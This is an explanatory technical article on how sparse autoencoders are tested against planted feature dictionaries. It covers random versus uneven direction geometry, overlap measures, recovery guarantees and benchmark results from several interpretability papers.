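# Random and uneven feature directions in synthetic tests of sparse autoencoders

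## What is a planted dictionary, and in what ways can its geometry be uneven?

A planted dictionary is a set of known vectors that researchers use to build artificial neural-network activations, so they can check whether an interpretability method recovers those vectors. The method is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers can't run this check on a real language model because they don't know its correct directions in advance. Most planted dictionaries consist of random unit vectors. The directions in trained networks appear to be less evenly arranged, which can mean several things.

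### Activations, features and superposition

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of D numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this list. The dimension D is 768 in Pythia-160M and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, two small open models that are often used in SAE experiments. The values in the residual stream for one token after a given layer form an activation vector a.

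Every layer adds to the same vector, so an activation can be treated as a sum of contributions, as *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) argues. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". When a feature is active, the network adds a multiple of a particular vector, called its feature direction, to the activation. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks store many concepts this way. It probably does not cover all of them, since *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that some quantities vary along curved surfaces and some concepts need several dimensions.

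A D-dimensional space can hold at most D mutually perpendicular directions. A network that stores more features than that must let some directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. For example, suppose a network stores three features as unit vectors 120° apart in a plane, and only the first feature is active, with strength t. The inner product of the activation with the first direction is t, and with each of the other two it is −t/2. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, then recovers all three values exactly. But if all three features are active with equal strength, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as for an input with no active features. No decoder can distinguish the two cases, as Shi and colleagues point out. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input.

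### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE takes in an activation a and returns an approximation â in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Each unit of the SAE is called a latent. The encoder subtracts a learned bias b_dec from the activation, takes the inner product with each latent's learned vector, and adds that latent's constant. The firing rule σ then sets most of these numbers to zero. ReLU keeps the positive ones, TopK keeps the k largest positive ones, and JumpReLU keeps those above a threshold learned for each latent. The decoder multiplies each nonzero value by that latent's decoder direction, a column of W_dec, then sums the results and adds b_dec back.

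Training minimises the squared distance between a and â, plus a penalty on firing, which in the simplest version is the sum of all firing values. TopK needs no penalty because its rule fixes the number of latents that fire. The L0 of an SAE is the average number of active latents per input. Latents normally far outnumber dimensions. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 32 latents per dimension, or 73,728 on Gemma-2-2B.

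No term in this loss refers to the directions that the larger network uses. Researchers hope that an accurate, sparse reconstruction will use those directions anyway, and they can test this with a planted dictionary.

### The generator

Almost all synthetic tests build activations from one equation:

a = Σ c_i d_i + b

Here d_1 to d_N are the planted directions, c_i is the coefficient of feature i on the current input (zero when the feature is inactive and positive otherwise), and b is a constant offset added to every activation. To make one activation, the experimenter randomly chooses which features fire, draws a strength for each, and adds up the scaled directions.

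Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge ran an early test of this kind in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Later tests are much larger. Korznikov and colleagues draw 3,200 directions uniformly from the sphere in 100 dimensions and use no offset. In the simpler of their two settings, every feature fires with probability 0.00625, so 20 are active on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, plant 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions and let features fire in correlated groups and in hierarchies. In a hierarchy, a "golden retriever" feature can fire only if its parent "dog" does.

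In such a test the experimenter knows the directions, their number, the offset, and the value of every coefficient on every input, whereas in a trained network only a is known. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts the trained network's case with compressed sensing, the classical theory of reconstructing sparse signals, which takes the dictionary as given and solves only for the coefficients. An SAE has to infer both. Classical results guarantee a unique dictionary when the coefficients are exactly sparse and the features combine in sufficiently varied ways, but features that regularly occur together break the second condition.

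Even under those guarantees, the dictionary is unique only up to order and scale. For example, latent 17 may correspond to planted feature 4,002, and doubling d_i while halving c_i leaves every activation unchanged. Experimenters therefore usually give planted directions length one, and they compare directions by cosine similarity, which ignores length.

### Measuring how directions are spread

The Gram matrix of a dictionary contains the inner product of each planted direction with every direction in the dictionary, including itself. For unit vectors, these entries are cosines, and the diagonal entries are all 1.

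The nearest-neighbour cosine ρ_mm measures local crowding. It is the largest absolute cosine between a planted direction and any other, averaged over all directions in the dictionary. It is zero when all directions are perpendicular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use ρ_mm to measure superposition in their benchmark, where it is about 0.15.

The effective dimension D_eff describes how spread out the dictionary is as a whole. It is one divided by the mean of the squared entries of the Gram matrix, including the diagonal.

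For the three vectors at 120°, every off-diagonal entry is −0.5, so the nearest neighbour of each direction has absolute cosine 0.5 and ρ_mm is 0.5. The nine squared entries are three ones and six quarters, which sum to 4.5. Their mean is 0.5, and D_eff is 2, the full dimension of the plane. Other arrangements in the same plane come out differently:

| Angles of the directions | ρ_mm | D_eff |
|---|---|---|
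| 0°, 120°, 240° | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0°, 20°, 90° | 0.74 | 1.80 |
| 0°, 20°, 40° | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| 0°, 20°, 90°, 110° | 0.94 | 2.00 |

The last two rows have the same ρ_mm but very different D_eff. In both, every direction has a neighbour 20° away. The directions in the third row all point roughly the same way, while those in the fourth form two tight pairs at right angles, which together cover the plane evenly. Coherence, a classical measure that appears in *Archetypal SAE* (2025), is the largest cosine between any two directions. It is 0.94 in each of the last three rows, so it does not distinguish them.

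D_eff can never exceed the real dimension D, for a reason that Shi and colleagues give in a slightly different form. The diagonal of the Gram matrix sums to N, so its eigenvalues also sum to N, and at most D of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when all D eigenvalues equal N/D. That minimum is N²/D, so the mean over the N² entries is at least 1/D and D_eff is at most D. Equality holds when **D** **D**ᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, where bold **D** is the matrix with the planted directions as its columns. Franco and colleagues formally define isotropic features by this condition. A low D_eff may only reflect a small number of directions, since three perpendicular vectors in a space of 768 dimensions have a D_eff of 3.

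### Scoring what the SAE found

Four scores compare a trained SAE with the planted dictionary. Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average cosine between each planted direction and its closest decoder direction, so one latent may count for several features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with planted directions one to one to maximize the total cosine, then averages the cosines over the pairs. The recovery rate is the share of planted directions whose cosine with some decoder direction exceeds a chosen threshold, which Korznikov and colleagues set at 0.8. Firing F1 treats a latent as a yes-or-no detector of its best-matching feature and takes the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature was active when the latent fired) and recall (how often the latent fired when the feature was active).

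Korznikov and colleagues keep the sign of the cosine, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drop it. The latter's MCC therefore gives the maximum score to a decoder direction exactly opposite to a planted one. All of these scores are harder to interpret when planted directions lie close together.

### Five kinds of unevenness

A constant offset is the simplest kind. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split each activation into the mean activation μ and a part that varies with the input. They define outlier severity γ as the length of μ divided by the length of σ, the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. In their example, one coordinate, called a rogue dimension, stays near 1,000 on every input while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. In 768 dimensions, σ would have length about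 28 and γ would be about 36. They report γ below 1 for GPT-2 and about 15 for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. An offset doesn't change the Gram matrix, so it doesn't change ρ_mm or D_eff. The mean μ can be sizeable even when the offset b is zero, because active coefficients are positive and frequent features shift the mean along their own directions.

Coefficients can also differ in variance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give their most frequent features a firing probability of up to 0.4 and their rarest 0.0005, with typical strengths between 4 and 5. The coefficient variance is roughly 6 for the most frequent features and roughly 0.008 for the rarest. Their benchmark therefore combines very unequal variances with nearly perpendicular directions. Its offset b is small, with a length of 0.5 compared with an average activation length of 28.

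Directions can cluster locally, so that each has a few close neighbours. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders on records of which words occur together in Wikipedia text and found that words on related topics had neighbouring directions. Researchers including Prieto and colleagues call this anisotropic superposition. The name can mislead, because a dictionary full of tight clusters may still be isotropic as a whole if the clusters are evenly spread, as in the table's last row. Local clustering raises ρ_mm but may leave D_eff unchanged.

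In global crowding, conversely, the directions are concentrated in part of the space and D_eff falls well below D, but neighbours need not be especially close. For example, a large set of directions could be spread out within a 100-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space, with no tight groups, and D_eff would be at most 100.

Finally, planted directions can have unequal lengths. Lengthening d_i and shrinking c_i by the same factor leaves the activations unchanged, so unequal lengths are meaningful only if the experimenter first fixes the distribution of the c_i and then lengthens some of the d_i. This affects the activations in the same way as giving those features larger coefficients.

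### Why uneven activations do not prove uneven directions

In a real network researchers can measure the spread of the activations but cannot see the directions, so it is tempting to infer one from the other. The covariance of the activations shows why the inference fails. Covariance is the matrix that records how much activations vary along every direction of the space. Write c for the list of coefficients and V for its covariance. The diagonal of V holds the variance of each coefficient, and the remaining entries show which coefficients rise and fall together. Subtracting the mean from a leaves **D** times the centred coefficients, and multiplying that by its own transpose and averaging gives

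Cov(a) = **D** V **D**ᵀ

The constant offset drops out of the covariance only if the mean μ is subtracted first. Otherwise the result also contains μμᵀ, and a large offset looks like a single direction with very large variance. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, centre the activations in this way before they compute the covariance and rescale every direction to equal variance.

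Activations can vary more in some directions than in others even when the feature directions are evenly spread. The three directions at 120° are exactly isotropic, so if their coefficients are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, the activations have variance 1.5 in every direction of the plane. If the first coefficient has variance 4 instead, the activations have variance 4.5 along the first direction and 1.5 perpendicular to it. Correlation has a similar effect. If all three variances are 1 but the second and third coefficients have a correlation of 0.5, the activations have variance 1.75 along the first direction and 0.75 perpendicular to it.

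Any covariance matrix can come from D perpendicular directions, with its eigenvectors as the directions and its eigenvalues as the variances of uncorrelated coefficients. So measuring covariance cannot rule out a perfectly even dictionary, however lopsided the covariance is.

The inference also fails in the other direction. Two unit directions 60° apart in a plane have a D_eff of 1.6. If each feature fires on a third of inputs with strength 1, and the two never fire together, much like the mutually exclusive siblings in SynthSAEBench, their coefficients have a correlation of −0.5. This exactly compensates for the angle, so the activations vary equally in all directions. The data consist of three points, 0, d_1 and d_2, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. An offset of d_1 with feature directions −d_1 and d_2 − d_1 gives the same triangle and is just as sparse. An SAE that learns its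 own bias could learn either description with the same loss.

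## Why are planted directions usually drawn at random?

Experimenters have to choose the planted directions themselves, and most draw them at random. They cannot copy a dictionary from a trained network because activation covariance does not determine the feature directions.

### From signal processing to sparse autoencoders

The practice comes from dictionary learning, the branch of signal processing that looks for a small set of vectors from which many signals can be built, each using only a few of them. In *K-SVD* (2006), Aharon et al. tested the algorithm of that name by filling a 20 × 50 matrix with random numbers and scaling each column to length one. They built 1,500 signals, each a random combination of three columns, and added noise. A planted column counted as found only if its absolute cosine with some learned column exceeded 0.99. They were following earlier tests of the same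 kind.

Aharon et al. drew the matrix entries from a uniform distribution but did not give its interval. Entries between −1 and 1 give columns that point roughly evenly in all directions, while entries between 0 and 1 give a very crowded dictionary, with a typical cosine of 0.75 between columns. To keep the learned columns spread out, Aharon et al. also recommend discarding one of any two that come too close and replacing it with a poorly reconstructed signal, which would do harm if the true dictionary contained close pairs.

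The theory from this period did not require random directions. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) made the coefficients random but allowed any dictionary whose directions did not overlap too much. Each coefficient was nonzero with probability p and, if nonzero, had a Gaussian value. They also simulated two directions in a plane, varying the cosine μ between them. As a rule of thumb for small p, errors were very rare when μ was below 1 − p. With p = 0.3, for example, directions only 46° apart could be recovered.

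Sharkey, Braun and Millidge adopted random directions for testing SAEs in 2022. They drew 512 directions uniformly from the sphere in 256 dimensions, with five features active on average. A reader asked under their post why they had not trained a small network to arrange the features. The reply was that trained toy networks seem to place features about as far apart as possible, and that random points in 256 dimensions are spread out roughly as well without any training. Their code was proprietary, but *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the result and released code that others could extend.

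The table gives the size of four such tests. The last column gives the nearest-neighbour cosine ρ_mm expected if the directions are uniform on the sphere, calculated with the formula derived below.

| Test | Directions | Dimensions | Active features | Expected ρ_mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon et al. | 50 | 20 | 3 | 0.53 |
| Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.36 |
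| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.15 |

"Random" therefore does not always mean "nearly orthogonal". In 20 dimensions, a typical random direction has a neighbour about 58° away.

### How SynthSAEBench builds an activation

The SynthSAEBench generator is the most elaborate of the four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first draw 768 independent Gaussian numbers for each feature and divide the resulting vector by its length. A Gaussian vector has no preferred direction, so the result is uniform on the sphere. They then take 100 small gradient steps that reduce the sum of squared cosines over all pairs of directions.

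These steps can change little, so the planted directions are still random for practical purposes. The sum of squared cosines determines the effective dimension D_eff, and a random dictionary of this size already has a D_eff of about 734 out of a possible 768. Even perfect optimisation would lower the root-mean-square cosine only from 0.0361 to 0.0352.

The generator draws one Gaussian number per feature, and a feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold set by its target probability. The numbers are weakly correlated, so some features tend to fire together. Each firing feature gets a strength drawn from a Gaussian distribution, with negative values set to zero.

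The generator then arranges 10,880 of the features in a hierarchy of 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and there are three levels below the root. It switches off any child whose parent is inactive and keeps at most one active child per parent. It also multiplies a child's strength by the ratio of its parent's strength to the parent's average. These rules would make the lower features much rarer than intended, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raise the initial firing probabilities to compensate. They chose the settings so that the mean and standard deviation of activation lengths match those at layer 10 of Pythia-160M.

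The hierarchy affects only the coefficients, so the direction for "golden retriever" is no closer to the direction for "dog" than to any other. The activations still cluster, because a child never appears without its parent. Two siblings at the bottom of a tree share three active ancestors, so if all the active features have equal strength, the tree's contributions to the two activations have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

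### The angles between random directions

Take two independent random unit vectors in D dimensions and rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis. The second is a Gaussian vector g divided by its length, so the squared cosine between them is

cos² θ = g_1² / (g_1² + g_2² + … + g_D²)

The squared cosine between two random directions in D dimensions is one squared Gaussian divided by the sum of D squared Gaussians, including that one. It follows a Beta(1/2, (D − 1)/2) distribution, and by symmetry its mean is 1/D. In 768 dimensions, a typical cosine is therefore about 1/√768, or 0.036, in size.

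*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) describes the same fact in terms of angles. The angle θ between two random directions in D dimensions has a probability density proportional to (sin θ)^(D−2), which peaks more sharply at 90° as D grows. In 768 dimensions the standard deviation is about 2°, so roughly 95% of pairs are between 86° and 94° apart.

The nearest neighbour is less typical, because it is the largest of many draws. Fix one planted direction. Its cosines with the other N − 1 are independent, so the probability that none of them exceeds x in absolute value is

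P(max ≤ x) = [F_D(x²)]^(N−1)

where F_D is the cumulative distribution function of the Beta distribution above. Integrating 1 − P from 0 to 1 gives the expected maximum, which is also the expected ρ_mm. With N = 16,384 and D = 768, numerical integration gives 0.148, in agreement with the benchmark's reported value of about 0.15.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also print a simple approximation, √(ln N / D), which they attribute to a Taylor expansion. It gives 0.112 for their benchmark. That can't be right, since a random direction in the benchmark has on average 29 neighbours with an absolute cosine above 0.112, and its nearest neighbour will almost always be closer than that. The usual extreme-value argument starts from the fact that a random cosine exceeds x in absolute value with probability of roughly e^(−Dx²/2). Setting N times this probability equal to 1 gives

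x = √(2 ln N / D)

which is 0.159. The printed formula lacks the 2.

The corrected version is slightly too high because e^(−Dx²/2) overstates the tail. Multiplying this expression by √(2/π) / (x√D), which is about 0.2 here, gives a more accurate estimate and changes the formula to √((2 ln N − ln ln N − ln π) / D), or 0.144. On average, one neighbour exceeds this level. The mean of the maximum is a little higher, 0.148, because the distribution of the maximum has a long upper tail.

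The missing factor does not affect the benchmark, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculated their curves from the exact formula. They are also right that ρ_mm depends only weakly on N, and the dependence is even weaker than they claim. They write that multiplying N by 100 adds about 2.1 to √(ln N), but starting from 16,384 features it adds only 0.67.

### Random directions are not the most spread out

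Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also claim that optimally placed directions would have essentially the same ρ_mm as random ones, but this is wrong at these sizes. Their claim is close to the reason given for the 2022 toy test.

The 2022 test could use the 256 coordinate axes plus the 256 columns of a Hadamard matrix, scaled to length one. A Hadamard matrix has entries that are all 1 or −1 and columns that are perpendicular to each other. Any two of these 512 directions have an absolute cosine of 0 or 1/16. The set's ρ_mm is 0.0625, compared with 0.20 for 512 random directions.

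Mathematicians have extended this construction to 129 perpendicular bases of the same 256-dimensional space, giving 33,024 directions, no two of which have a cosine above 1/16. Splitting 768 dimensions into three blocks of 256 and putting a third of the benchmark's features in each would therefore give a ρ_mm of at most 0.0625, less than half the random value. A trained network could in principle pack its features either more evenly or less evenly than a random draw.

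### What near-orthogonality guarantees

The simplest guarantee in compressed sensing, where the dictionary is known, uses the coherence μ, here with cosines taken in absolute value.

If two different sets of coefficients, each with at most k nonzero entries, gave the same activation, then their difference would be a combination of at most 2k directions that sums to zero. Consider the Gram matrix of those 2k directions. It has ones on the diagonal, and the other entries in any row add up to at most (2k − 1)μ in absolute value. If that sum is below 1, the matrix is invertible and no such combination exists. The sparse solution is therefore unique whenever

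k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

Under the same condition, minimising the sum of absolute coefficients finds the solution with the fewest nonzero entries. This is useful because searching for that solution directly is computationally intractable in general, as Gribonval and Schnass explain.

By the limit law of Cai and colleagues for the smallest angle, the benchmark's coherence μ is about 0.2. At that coherence the bound covers only two active features, while the benchmark has 34 on average. No other arrangement of the directions would raise the bound to 34, because the mean squared cosine has a minimum. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, this means μ is at least 0.035, and at that value the bound would cover only 14 active features.

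The coherence bound is pessimistic because it assumes that all overlaps are as bad as the worst one and add up in the same direction. The restricted isometry property avoids this by looking at whole groups of directions. A dictionary has the property at sparsity s if, for every set of coefficients c with at most s nonzero entries,

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖**D**c‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²

with a small constant δ. In other words, every small group of directions behaves almost like a perpendicular set. When this holds at about twice the number of active features, with δ small enough, minimising the sum of absolute coefficients recovers them exactly.

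We know of no efficient way to check whether a given large dictionary has the property, but a random dictionary has it with overwhelming probability once D exceeds a constant times k ln(N/k). For the benchmark, k ln(N/k) is 34 × ln(482), or about 210, and D is 768. The constants in rigorous proofs are often too large for this ratio to count as a guarantee, but the required D grows far more slowly with k than it does under the coherence bound. According to Shi and colleagues, sparse optimisation can succeed with a width that grows linearly with the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas a single linear map that recovers every combination needs a width that grows nearly quadratically.

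An SAE encoder uses inner products instead of such an optimisation. The inner product of an activation with d_i is c_i plus interference from the other active features. Each of them adds its strength times a random cosine. With 34 active features, the interference has a standard deviation of about √(34/768), or 0.21, times a typical feature strength. An encoder that already used the planted directions could therefore usually tell an active feature from an inactive one.

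### Known and unknown dictionaries

These guarantees do not apply to an SAE, which also has to learn the dictionary. With a known dictionary, minimising the sum of absolute coefficients is a convex problem, so it has no misleading local minima. Gribonval and Schnass point out that the problem is not convex when the dictionary is also unknown. They prove that the true dictionary is a local minimum when the number of training samples is at least a constant times K ln K, where K is the number of directions. Gradient descent will therefore find it from a good starting point, but the theorem does not rule out other minima. It also covers only bases, in which K equals the dimension, so it does not apply to superposition.

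Schnass's *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* extends the result to dictionaries with more directions than dimensions. She assumes that the directions are exactly isotropic and the coefficients follow a symmetric random distribution. The guarantee is again for a local minimum. Coefficients in SAE tests are never negative, so they do not meet the symmetry assumption.

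Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that SAE training can go wrong even when feature directions are perpendicular. In their example, there are two perpendicular features, only one of which is active on any input, and two latents. One latent fires for both features and has a decoder direction halfway between them, while the other never fires. Adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce the error, so training can stall there even though a perfect solution exists. They also give a case in which the loss is almost zero but none of the learned directions matches a planted one. Near-orthogonality limits interference between features, but it does not ensure that a low reconstruction loss means the SAE has learned the right directions.

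### The comparison with a billion features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso justify the size of their benchmark by comparing it with a real model. They estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would produce a ρ_mm of about 0.15. For a billion random directions, the exact formula gives 0.129 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and 0.136 in 2,048, so the estimate is roughly right if the model's directions are random.

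Even on that assumption, ρ_mm is a poor guide to the number of features. In 2,304 dimensions, a million random directions would give a ρ_mm of 0.104, and reaching the benchmark's 0.148 would take hundreds of billions. Two sets of directions with the same ρ_mm can also have different amounts of interference. The root-mean-square cosine is 0.036 in the benchmark and would be 0.021 in Gemma, so the benchmark would have more interference with the same number of active features.

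The comparison depends on the assumption that directions are random. A few thousand features in a real model could produce a ρ_mm far above 0.15 if they come in tight groups, and a large number could stay below it if they are packed carefully. There is evidence that directions in trained networks do not look random.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge much of this. They list as limitations that they do not try to model complex feature geometry beyond the overlap caused by superposition, and that they do not know how to set the number of features or the level of superposition. They present the benchmark as a minimum standard, arguing that an SAE that fails when features are exact linear directions has little hope on a real model. That argument holds only if random directions are also no harder to recover than the real ones. Their experiments vary the dimension, the correlations, the firing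 probabilities, the spread of strengths and the depth of the hierarchy, but the directions are always random.

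## How well do sparse autoencoders recover random directions?

In tests on random directions, recovery ranges from almost complete to almost zero. It depends mostly on the number of features, how rarely they fire, and the training method. Geometry matters less because large random dictionaries are similar to one another.

### One latent per feature

Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs favourable conditions, with 3,200 latents for 3,200 planted directions in 100 dimensions and a target L0 equal to the true average of 20. They trained TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the largest firing values across a batch of inputs, so one input may use 30 latents and another 10. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents, and each group must reconstruct the activation alone, which pushes general features into the smallest group. The team measured reconstruction quality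 by explained variance, which is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations.

When every feature fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions at a cosine of 0.8. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, yet all three explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves training less room to find alternative descriptions of the data. This may be right, but BatchTopK's poor result is odd because its looser rule matches the data better. The number of active features varies between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, while TopK always uses 20 latents.

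In a more realistic setting, firing probabilities ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7–9%, and nearly all the recovered directions belonged to the most frequent features. If recovery followed frequency exactly, the 43% recovered by TopK would be the features that fire more than about once in 1,100 inputs, which produce nearly 99% of all firings. The 8% recovered by the other types would produce about 55%. The recovery rate counts all features equally, but rare features have very little effect on the loss.

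### How much variance can unrelated directions explain?

Korznikov and colleagues write that people would normally read an explained variance of 0.67 as reasonably strong reconstruction. In 100 dimensions it is weak. Suppose the decoder directions are random and have nothing to do with the planted ones, and the SAE uses the k latents that best align with each activation. Let α² be the average squared cosine between those latents and the activation. With the best possible coefficients, the explained variance is roughly

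q / (1 + q), where q = kα² / ((1 − α²)(1 − k/D))

For the best 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, α² is about 0.078 and the formula gives 0.68. The three SAEs that failed when all features were equally frequent therefore reconstructed about as well as an untrained decoder could have. This fits a hypothesis that Korznikov and colleagues propose but do not claim to have confirmed, that when decoder directions stay near random, the encoder mainly selects useful combinations of them.

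### A benchmark with too few latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents for their benchmark, a quarter of the number of features. They trained five types of SAE on 200 million activations each, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five random seeds. The types were BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, the standard ReLU SAE with a penalty on firing values, and matching pursuit. The matching-pursuit SAE has no encoder. It picks the latent that best aligns with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains until it has picked k latents.

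Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and firing F1 but reconstructed poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed similarly to each other and fell between these two. The best F1 of any SAE was about 0.88. Raising the L0 increased recall and lowered precision, and no L0 gave high values of both. The ranking of the SAEs mostly held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, firing probabilities and depth of the hierarchy. The exception was when they made feature strengths vary widely. The standard SAE then had the best MCC, and they say they do not know why.

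They also used the true labels to train logistic regression probes, which are linear classifiers, for the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974. Each probe takes one inner product with the activation and applies a threshold, much as an SAE latent does. A simple encoder can therefore detect the frequent features despite the overlap between random directions, so most of the SAEs' shortfall must come from what they learn. The comparison is slightly inexact because an SAE's latents need not correspond to the same 4,096 features.

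Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on the same benchmark and got a different order:

| SAE | Explained variance, k = 20 | MMCS, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | MMCS, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka comes last here but came first for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test TopK. Several things could explain the difference. MMCS, unlike MCC, lets one latent count for several features. Neither an L0 of 20 nor one of 100 is close to the benchmark's true L0 of 34. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed the Matryoshka training loss to revive latents that had stopped firing, which improved their results.

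The SAE widths probably differed too. If each of 4,096 latents covered four nearly perpendicular directions, its cosine with each would be about 0.5, so an SAE of that width could not average 0.825 over all 16,384 planted directions. Korznikov and colleagues either used wider SAEs or averaged over latents.

### More overlap, better reconstruction

To change the overlap, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the 16,384 features and varied the dimension D from 256 to 1,536. They trained every SAE at an L0 of 25 and scaled the number of training activations by (D/768)^0.6, from about 100 million to 300 million. For random directions, the expected nearest-neighbour cosine ρ_mm is about 0.25 at the smallest dimension and 0.105 at the largest.

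As D fell and overlap grew, explained variance fell for every SAE type except matching pursuit, where it rose while MCC and F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching-pursuit SAEs use chance overlaps between directions to improve reconstruction without learning the features. They suggest this may be why SAEs with simple linear encoders are hard to outperform.

The formula for unrelated directions makes the effect less surprising. With 4,096 random latents and 25 active, it gives an explained variance of about 0.12 in 1,536 dimensions and 0.47 in 256. Any vector is easier to approximate in a smaller space, whether or not it is made of features. A matching-pursuit SAE is well suited to using this because it chooses each latent to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. A linear encoder computes all its inner products at once, so more overlap between directions just makes its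 inputs noisier.

Overlap and dimension change together in the sweep, so it cannot fully separate their effects. But it shows that an SAE can improve at reconstruction while getting worse at recovery.

### More features in the same space

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, kept the dimension at 768 and varied the number of random directions from 3,072 to 12,288, with 60 features active on average. They trained each SAE five times on a million activations. The table gives their results when all features fire equally often. Its second column is the expected ρ_mm for random directions. MCC has its usual meaning in the table, although Choi and colleagues use it for a correlation between coefficients.

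| Planted directions | Expected ρ_mm | ReLU SAE, MCC | TopK SAE, MCC | TopK SAE, explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 6,144 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 9,216 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 12,288 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

TopK's score of 0.18 is close to chance, since an untrained random decoder would score at most 0.15. Its explained variance is also near 0.42, the value the formula gives for unrelated directions.

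The geometry is unlikely to have caused this collapse. Nearest neighbours are only slightly closer in the largest dictionary than in the smallest, and the interference on each latent stays at about √(60/768), or 0.28 times a typical feature strength. But the largest dictionary has four times as many directions to learn, and each fires a quarter as often. The ReLU SAE also kept working at larger dictionary sizes than TopK, the only type that succeeded in Korznikov and colleagues' equal-frequency test, so no firing rule is best on random directions in general.

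Choi and colleagues then tested whether the encoder was the problem. They fixed each trained decoder and used iterative optimisation to find the coefficients for each activation separately. With 3,072 directions, this raised the correlation between the ReLU SAE's coefficients and the true ones from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 directions, the correlation for the TopK SAE stayed at 0.02. Inferring the coefficients more accurately helps only if the decoder has learned roughly the right directions.

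Their own method, ConSDL, uses this optimisation throughout training in place of an encoder. For each activation, it finds sparse coefficients under a penalty, then refits the nonzero ones without the penalty, which would otherwise shrink them. It then updates the decoder, with an extra loss that pushes apart overly similar directions that fire on the same input. ConSDL recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings, which combined four dictionary sizes with four degrees of inequality in firing frequency. It used the same data as the ordinary SAEs, so they did not fail for lack of information. At the largest dictionary size, ConSDL takes about ten times as long to train as a TopK SAE.

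### Competition between latents and rare features

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, also drop the encoder. Their method, BeFOND, gives each latent a probability of being active and updates all the probabilities over several steps. A latent gains support from the activation and loses it when overlapping active latents already account for the same evidence. In their example, wet grass could mean rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof points to rain, which makes the sprinkler less likely even though the grass is just as wet.

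They prove that an encoder that uses one inner product per latent cannot compute the exact probability that a feature is active if the feature's direction overlaps with another but is not parallel to it. The proof covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, but not TopK, in which each latent's firing depends on all the others. This limit seems to have little effect at the benchmark's normal overlap, since the logistic probes also use one inner product each and reach 0.974 on frequent features.

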